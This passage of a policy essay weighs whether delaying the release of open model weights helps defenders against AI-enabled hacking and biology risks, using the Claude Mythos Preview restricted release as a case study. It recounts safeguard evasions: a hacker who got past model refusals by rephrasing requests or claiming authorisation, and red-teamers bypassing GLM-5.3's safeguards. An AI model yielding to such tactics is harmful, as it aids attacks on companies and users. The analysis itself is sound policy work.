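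CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a biology test that measures safeguards rather than capability. CAISI scored whether the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were right, so a model could do badly by giving detailed but wrong answers. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

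CAISI's general science tests are only slightly more informative. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, while three leading closed models scored 79% to 83%. So GLM-5.2 was probably not far behind in textbook science. But a person attempting dangerous laboratory work also needs practical help when experiments go wrong, and exam questions do not test whether a model can provide it.

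Developers may find it easier to keep dangerous biology out of an open model than to keep out hacking skills. A good programmer needs many of the same skills as a hacker, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks after the company removed the security data. Most users, by contrast, never need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without dual-use biology. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. It is also unclear whether a model hundreds of times larger would infer some of the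 missing material.

Filtering worked less well for Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. James Black and colleagues (2025) later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on such viruses. Even a filter that nobody could undo would lengthen the lag only if every publisher of a leading open model used one, because anyone seeking help with dangerous biology could download an unfiltered model instead.

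## What a delay of months is worth

Premise 4 of the futility argument is that a short delay does little for safety. In hacking, the delay is about four to seven months, which is long enough to repair a web browser but far too short to replace the old computer systems in a country's hospitals. The value of the delay depends mostly on how long the defenders' work takes and how soon they start.

### Buffers instead of lasting bans

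Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made one of the clearest arguments for short delays in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They wanted governments and companies to track advanced chips, lock down weights and build safeguards into models. Toner agreed that AI might soon help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, but thought it a mistake to try to keep such models from terrorists indefinitely.

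A ban aimed at misuse has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which takes less and less computing power to reach. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Enforcement would therefore have to reach smaller and smaller groups, whereas makers of nuclear weapons still need enriched uranium, which is scarce.

Toner also criticises supporters of open release for ending the argument there, because attackers remain a threat even if a ban fails. She suggests treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She supports limited measures to lengthen it, including the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private at first. She adds that many people who call for nonproliferation,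 when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two.

### Adapting to a capability that will spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, explain what this preparation could involve. They divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer builds a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Withholding weights intervenes at the second step. Adaptation takes the first two steps as given and intervenes at the other three. Against attacks on power grids and hospitals, for example, it could include:

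- **avoidance**, which makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements to track down and prosecute attackers;
- **defence**, which makes the attempt fail, for instance by using AI to find and repair flaws first;
- **remedy**, which limits the damage afterwards, for instance with backup generators and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

People can prepare some remedies long before the dangerous model exists. A hospital can install a backup generator in advance because it will keep the hospital running whichever flaw attackers use, but programmers can't repair a flaw until someone finds it.

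Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep doing this. Knowing about a danger is not enough, and they point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its effects became widely understood. They recommend that AI companies release frontier systems in stages to give everyone else more time to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

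### Counting exposed months

Suppose defenders start work when a capability first appears at the frontier and need *D* months to prepare. If the capability becomes freely available after *L* months, the period in which attackers have it and the defence is unfinished lasts

max(0, *D* − *L*) months.

The table uses both ends of the range AISI measured for hacking. AISI describes the gap as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare.

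| Months defenders need | Exposed months, no lag | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 36 | 36 | 32 | 29 |

If the work takes a year, a lag of four months shortens the period of exposure by a third, and a lag of seven months shortens it by more than half. If the work takes three years, even a seven-month lag shortens the period by less than a fifth.

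This formula treats people as completely exposed until the last day of the work, but many defences improve gradually. Suppose attackers with the capability would do harm at a rate of *h* per month against an unprepared society, and that this rate falls steadily to zero over the *D* months. The total harm is then

*h*(*D* − *L*)<sup>2</sup> / 2*D*.

With *D* = 12, the total harm is 6*h* with no lag, 2.7*h* with a lag of four months and 1.0*h* with a lag of seven. Under this formula, a four-month lag prevents 56% of the harm and a seven-month lag prevents 83%. The first month of delay is worth the most, because it protects people when they are least prepared. This weakens premise 4, at least where defenders can make steady progress. The simpler formula is a better fit when a defence is useless until it is finished.

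Toner also suggests lengthening the buffer by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier. If defenders start *F* months before the capability appears, the exposed period shrinks to max(0, *D* − *L* − *F*). A month of warning shortens that period as much as a month of withholding does, without depriving anyone of a model. According to Bernardi and colleagues, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding vulnerabilities to spread.

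Planning is difficult because nobody knows *L* in advance. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor gave defenders "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected open Chinese models to match it within 18 months, as Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported. Less than five months after the announcement, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. An organisation that had planned on Clark's full 18 months would have been exposed for more than a year.

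### What the formula assumes

The calculation only works if defenders have the capability while attackers do not. If a small software company has to wait for open weights before it can search its own code, it starts when the attackers do and is exposed for all *D* months, however long the lag was.

Open weights might also speed up the defence. Suppose a defensive job takes 10 months if everyone has the weights and 14 if only selected users have access to the model. With a lag of six months, publishing at once leaves 10 months of exposure and withholding leaves eight. If the job takes 18 months with selected access, withholding leaves 12 months of exposure, so publishing is better. Withholding shortens the exposure only if it slows the defenders by less than the lag.

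Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that what matters is how quickly attackers and defenders each adopt AI. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. He would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse. That would help defenders start sooner while keeping the delay gained by withholding weights. But he also wants American companies to publish more weights, which could shorten that delay.

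A closed model's safeguards also have to stop attackers from using the capability through the developer's own service. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a careless hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker rephrased the request or insisted that the work was authorised. Withholding the weights gave those companies no buffer against this ordinary kind of hacking.

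Defenders also have to use the time. If each month of delay leads them to start a month later, they gain nothing. If they have no prospect of building a defence, *D* is infinite and delay only postpones the harm. Toner accepts that a buffer might fail for this reason, or because several new threats arrive at once. She does not extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

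Finally, the formula counts exposed months but doesn't measure how bad they would be. *Monday AI Radar 21* quotes an estimate that publishing Mythos's weights in early 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view that it would have caused more security incidents but not a wholly new level of risk. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* cites earlier alarms about GPT-2 and GPT-4 that faded.

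Lambert's main evidence is that little seemed to change in the first month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. But defenders had almost five months' notice by then, so a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been published in April. Lambert became more nervous after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October.

### The same lag in every generation

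A lag that recurs with each new model also has a lasting effect. Suppose the frontier's ability doubles every *d* months and open models always trail by *L* months. Open models then have a constant fraction of the frontier's ability:

open ability / frontier ability = 2<sup>−*L*/*d*</sup>.

In the Lyptus Research study that The Decoder described, *L* and *d* were both 5.7 months, so the fraction is 2<sup>−1</sup>, or one half. When the best closed models can complete hacking tasks that take an expert three hours, open models can complete tasks that take an hour and a half. After another 5.7 months, closed models can complete six-hour tasks and open models three-hour tasks. As long as both values hold, freely available models have half the frontier's measured ability.

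AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a faster pace. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. At the 4.7-month pace, open models that lag by four to seven months can complete tasks 55% to 36% as long as those the frontier models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but AISI could not measure precisely by how much because the two models completed almost all of its longest tasks. A lag of the same number of months represents a larger gap in ability when the frontier moves faster.

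If the harm attackers do with open models were proportional to the length of the tasks those models can complete, a permanent lag of one doubling would halve the harm at every date, not just for the first 5.7 months. But proportional harm is only a guess, because attackers may do no damage with a model that can complete nine tenths of an attack and a great deal with one that is slightly better.

The constant fraction also doesn't protect against a fixed capability, since open models still reach today's frontier in 5.7 months. It mainly helps defenders who use the best closed models, because those models can always handle tasks twice as long as the attackers' models can. Bernardi and colleagues recommend using this lead. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases, but not well enough to replace other preparations.

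When defences are slow, periods of exposure can also overlap. If each doubling requires a new round of defensive work that takes 12 months, each round leaves society exposed for 6.3 months. A new period of exposure starts every 5.7 months, before the last one ends, so society is always exposed to the latest public capability. If a round takes nine months, society is exposed 58% of the time; without the lag, it would be exposed all the time. If a round takes less than 5.7 months, defenders finish before attackers get the capability.

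### From browser updates to vaccines

Software that updates itself is among the quickest things to defend, but even its users remain exposed after a programmer writes a fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends out the updated browser. GLM-5.3 used these changes to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, with about $1,000 of computing power. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

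Defenders who use a buffer to repair hundreds of flaws will create many such gaps. They need to finish delivering the fixes, not just writing them, before an open model can exploit the flaws. The programmer jyn thinks that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes" (*a year to fix security*).

Hospitals, factories and power companies take longer. They often run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off, and some have no security staff. Toner suggests a large programme to teach operators of critical infrastructure about the coming attacks and help them change their practices. This would probably take years, so a lag of four to seven months would cover only the beginning.

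In biology, the times vary even more. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, one of the fastest ever developed, was first authorised almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. Manufacturing and distributing enough doses took much longer. Developers can't start on a vaccine against a newly engineered virus until scientists identify it, which may be after the attack. In that case, withholding a model would postpone the attack without giving vaccine developers a head start.

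The lag is more useful for defences that work against many viruses. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect outbreaks early, broad-spectrum antivirals and rules requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. A government could buy many masks in six months but is unlikely to develop a new antiviral in that time.

Apart from the vaccine's, the times in this table are rough estimates.

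| Defence | Time needed | What a lag of 4 to 7 months covers |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software that updates itself | Weeks to months | Most or all of the work |
| Securing hospitals and power grids | Years | The most urgent repairs |
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Months to years | A substantial part |
| Introducing DNA screening rules | A year or more | Part of the work |
| Developing a vaccine against a new virus | 11 months in a very fast case | Nothing, if the virus is unknown until the attack |

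Premise 4 is therefore weak for widely used software and much stronger for biology, where the potential harm may be greatest.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan favor putting the effort into resilience. They object most to what they call extraordinary interventions, which tend to restrict people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies that did not cause the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. A government order against publishing weights could do all three. They also expect such powers to keep growing, since AI will not be the last digital technology that people can use for both good and harm.

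An episode from June 2026 supports their worry about escalation. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, and the government responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos for all foreign nationals. The rule was so hard to comply with that Anthropic withdrew both products completely. Legitimate users lost access even though Anthropic had published no weights.

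In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned that restriction can weaken defences. If many products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects every product that uses it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. Restriction also leaves most outside researchers without the deep access that some safety work requires.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the internet. When worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, developers responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. For a while, though, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and think earlier government action might have reduced the damage.

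### The time that resilience takes

That painful period is a reason to want a delay. Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is not good at providing them. If they are right, *D* is long, and defenders will need the extra time that testing before release could give them.

Resilience reduces *D* and delay increases *L*. The exposed period depends only on the difference between them, so until that period reaches zero, taking a month off *D* helps as much as adding a month to *L*, and the better policy is the one that does so with fewer drawbacks. The first few months of delay have fairly few drawbacks, because they come from developers' own decisions and the time that followers need to catch up. Extending the lag to two years would probably require the licensing and surveillance that Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan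 all oppose. So beyond the first few months, money spent on faster repairs is likely to achieve more than further restriction.

A long restriction is also risky if people rely on it. Suppose defenders expect it to last two years and spread their work over that period, but a leak or a cheaper training method makes the capability public after six months. They are then exposed for the remaining 18 months. If they had expected only six months, they might have started with the most dangerous flaws and finished some of the work sooner.

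A developer could instead decide when to publish based on how prepared defenders are. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model can be above or below the threshold of acceptable risk, depending on how resilient society is when it is released. Timing publication this way would avoid withholding a model after defences are ready, though a competitor might still publish an equally capable one first.

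It would also require a measure of readiness. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes first specifying the shock a society should be able to withstand, then identifying the capacities that would help. For a model that finds software flaws, a simpler measure might be the share of affected computers with the fixes installed.

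## A test case from 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the closest thing so far to a real trial of an adaptation buffer. Selected defenders had the model for almost five months before anyone could download one nearly as good at building attacks. They used the time to find thousands of serious flaws, but by the end of the buffer, open-source developers had fixed only a small share of those reported to them.

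### Who had access, and when

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

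Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing, promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
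|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 selected organisations |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | The public, as a service |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, as a service with safeguards |
| Mid-June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as weights |
| 28 August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, as weights |

The first partners had a 143-day head start before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, which is within the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking in general. The organisations that joined on 2 June had only 87 days. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), this second group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which probably need longer to repair their systems than a browser maker does. Everyone else had no head start with Mythos Preview. From 9 June they could pay for Fable 5, but its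 safeguards limited its use in security work.

Export controls also interrupted access to Mythos 5, the next version, in June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that the company later restored access for a set of US organisations.

Open-weight models caught up at finding flaws sooner than at exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws in targeted tests, about two months after the April announcement. Z.ai needed about two and a half more months to publish a model that came close to Mythos at building attacks. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models in this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Z.ai took less than three months from that date, though it is only one company. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past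 GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

### How large a leap it was

Delaying the spread of Mythos Preview was worth little if it was hardly more dangerous than the models attackers already had. Sceptics have a good case that this was true of its ability to find software flaws. A month before the announcement, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025.

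Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence up to June. The start-up AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But curl is a hard test because people had already checked it with several AI scanners.

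Epoch AI also found that 21 large organisations recorded more serious flaws after the announcement, 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many of these flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

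The evidence on building attacks is much stronger. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking benchmarks (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models equal because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both scored close to the maximum. AISI's tests included no active defenders, so it concluded only that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems.

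The public had little data to judge any of this in April. The Atlantic Council complained that organisations making sweeping claims should have published more about the types of flaw, the cost of finding them and how maintainers responded. It argued that they could have combined and anonymised the data to avoid revealing any flaw too early. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had warned that the model would be a disaster in criminal hands, later put himself at "50/50" on the charge of exaggeration in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

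Suppose the sceptics are right about finding flaws and Epoch AI is right about building attacks. Then excluded defenders lost fairly little, because they could have found many of the same flaws with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. The restriction mainly withheld the ability to exploit flaws, which attackers need more than defenders do, although defenders also use it to check that a flaw is real. This makes the restriction look better targeted, but it also suggests Glasswing's partners owed much of their success to Anthropic's money and help.

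Some sceptics also point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public without causing a catastrophe. That is a reasonable argument against limiting Mythos Preview to 50 organisations when Anthropic could have sold it with safeguards. It is a much weaker argument for publishing the weights, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Anthropic reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and keeps a public count. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed the following figures.

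| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted 97 patches for 1,596 reports. But the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

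Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck calculated a lower fix rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws that Anthropic's more detailed ledger marks as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives Garrity's count of another 4,866 that Anthropic has reported to maintainers. These figures give a rate of about 4%.

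KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which a patch appeared after the report, even if the maintainer never replied, while VulnCheck used the ledger's "fixed" label. The larger figure is the better measure of safety, because a patch protects users whether or not the maintainer replied. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

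VulnCheck notes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. The comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers, who had not heard about most of those findings. But Anthropic did report almost 2,800 more flaws in those two months, and hardly any of them were marked as fixed.

People could not check the reports fast enough. By October, Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. It then offered maintainers a tool for requesting scans and sorting the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for all of their reports. Stenberg assessed 34 reports about curl and found that 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were still undecided.

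Those results look very different from those of outside firms, which confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But the firms reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. A valid report may therefore give a maintainer nothing useful to do. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

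Large companies have more people to do this work. Anthropic said in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but its ledger does not show what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Microsoft had other models besides Mythos, so the restricted release can account for only part of that volume. The October fixes also came too late to benefit fully from the head start, because attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 since August.

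### The risk in a late repair

Publishing a fix also became riskier once attackers could use GLM-5.3, because the model can turn it into an attack before users receive the fix. In the Firefox tests by Ament and colleagues, the model did this for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The price of about $1,000 per version excludes a lot of preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and never got an attack to work. Against the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Lambert adds that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious web page.

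Mythos Preview had already shown a similar skill. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches. The two experiments measured success differently, so they do not show which model is better. Still, the general skill had spread from a restricted model to a public one within months.

This makes early repairs more valuable than late ones. Before GLM-5.3, the attackers who could make use of a published fix mostly had rare expertise or access to a leading closed model. Now someone with neither can use one too, if they can afford the computing power. Maintainers still have to patch thousands of the flaws Anthropic reported. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, which is still a much longer interval than 48 hours.

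Attackers were already moving quickly in ordinary cases. Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, reported that in September they began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage code, one day after its disclosure. A company that installs updates once a month would have been too late, whether or not AI models were restricted.

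### Black October

Eight weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, people began to speak of "Black October" after a burst of serious software flaws was disclosed. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, listed eight sets of flaws from about a week. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that PHP's developers scheduled emergency fixes after details leaked. Another flaw could let outsiders run their own code on companies' GitLab servers. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) traces the flaw through 12 years of releases.

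These are disclosures, not attacks, and the wave may partly be good news, because defenders who search harder will disclose more flaws. Several stronger closed models were also available by then, so the dates do not show which models people used to find these flaws. But the wave shows how much was still broken six months after Glasswing began. It also exposed a danger in finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them, because the more unfixed flaws people know about, the more chances there are for accidental leaks. Besides the PHP leak, Silcock's list includes Linux flaws that somebody posted in the wrong group chat.

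On 30 October, Nathan Lambert reconsidered his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had become public in April. He still largely agreed with it, but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry makes software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

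Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. What happened in October was closer to the first. He had also called the warnings about open weights a falsifiable prediction, but events since August can test that prediction only for GLM-5.3, which arrived after defenders had had months to prepare.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded for the year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. That steady share is less reassuring than it may seem, because the total has more than doubled and so the number of exploited flaws has too, from under 700 to about 1,400. It does suggest that attackers have not started using most of what AI finds.

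Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, offered a plausible reason in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026). He wrote that criminals still make money from years-old flaws, and that he had seen no rise in attacks using previously unknown ones. If he is right, keeping criminals from using a model that finds new flaws achieves little until people fix the old ones.

Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two (0.45%) that have been exploited. At the general rate of exploitation, there would have been about six. Garrity treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, and some of the flaws may indeed be of little use to attackers. But Anthropic reports flaws privately and waits before publishing the details, so a successful programme would also produce a low figure.

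### The months nobody observed

Nobody can observe what would have happened from April to August 2026 if Mythos Preview's weights had been on the internet. Comparing those months with earlier ones does not help much, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and started Daybreak, its own programme for defenders, during the same period. If attacks had stayed rare, the reason might have been that the restriction prevented them or that the model was never that dangerous.

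The clearest evidence that the head start helped is modest. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger. Maintainers had probably made most of them before GLM-5.3's release. With Mythos's weights, attackers could have searched for those flaws before they were fixed, and would probably have found some of them before defenders did. This makes the strong version of the futility argument, that restriction achieves nothing, unlikely. It does not settle the weak version, that restriction does more harm than good, because nobody has measured the attacks it prevented or the work that excluded defenders could not do.

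The shortage of people to check and fix flaws counts in favour of the restriction. Publishing the weights in April would have let many more people search for flaws, when maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. Attackers would also have gained a skill that most of them lacked. But many Glasswing partners also used Mythos Preview to write patches, and open weights would have given every maintainer that help. Whether it would have made up for the extra reports depends on how many of the model's patches a maintainer could accept without long checking, which the published figures do not include.

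Uren argued in June that keeping such models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for everyone to have one. He was right that the restriction would not last. But Microsoft's October patches and the thousands of reported vulnerabilities that remained unpatched suggest that defenders could have used more time.

Researchers could still measure part of the benefit. They could run GLM-5.3 on the same programs as they stood on 7 April and on 28 August, and count how many of the flaws it can exploit in the older versions are gone from the newer ones. Comparing the partners' software with similar software outside the programme would help separate Glasswing's effect from that of the general rise in AI bug-hunting. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose partners whose software matters most, and many already had large security teams.

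## Whether restrictions bind only those who obey the law

Many defenders of open release say that criminals and hostile states ignore restrictions, so the restrictions bind only researchers, companies and hobbyists. *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models*, by the security company Corgea, describes those who comply as "the people who least need to be stopped". If this is right, it supports premise 5 of the futility argument, that withholding mainly burdens legitimate users.

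The claim that restrictions bind only those who obey the law is true of some rules but misleading about others, because a restriction can work even if the criminal doesn't obey it. A law against selling explosives without a licence binds shops, so it can make bombs harder to build even if bombers don't know about it. Rules about model weights can likewise apply to four kinds of people or companies.

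| Who has to comply | Typical rule | How a criminal can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Licence terms that forbid harmful uses | Ignore them |
| Publisher | A duty not to release certain weights | Use a model from a country without the rule |
| Host | A duty to remove weights or check customers | Find another copy, another host or a private machine |
| Exporter | A permit for sending weights abroad | Use a leaked copy or a foreign model |

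### Licence terms

To enforce a licence, a developer must learn of the breach, identify the user and go to court. Publishers of weights cannot see what users do, as NTIA notes, so they usually hear of a breach from somebody else. A ransomware gang that already risks prison for extortion has little reason to worry about a breach of contract.

States can ignore licences too. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back.

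Licences work better on companies with customers and a reputation. Willison (2026) quotes the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. After reports in March 2026 that the coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot confirmed this and said Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. But a company like Cursor was unlikely to use the model for extortion, with or without a licence.

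### Publishers and borders

A criminal cannot break a rule against publishing weights unless he already has them. The rule binds the few companies that can train a model near the frontier, and these have offices, investors and well-known names. A government can easily see whether they comply, because anyone can see when weights have been published.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that such rules burden companies that did not cause the harm. This is a serious objection about fairness, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail.

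Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. A similar test for model weights would leave Meta and Z.ai free to publish almost anything, since neither intends to help a particular attacker. A useful rule would have to depend on how dangerous the model is, and would therefore bind publishers with good intentions.

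The main weakness of a rule on publishers is that it applies only in the country that makes it. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Barring American companies from publishing would not have changed the open frontier's lag on that index, while barring Chinese companies would have increased it by up to 84 days. Increasing it much further would have required a rule in both countries, and Mistral could still have published from France.

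David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is persuasive for a skill that Chinese open-weight models already have, but much less so for one that only a closed American model has, because the American developer still controls when that skill becomes public.

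### Hosts

Removing a model from Hugging Face or a similar site mainly stops casual users. Rules on companies that rent out models could achieve more, since the strongest open-weight models are too large for most people's computers. Kimi K3, for example, is a 1.56-terabyte download.

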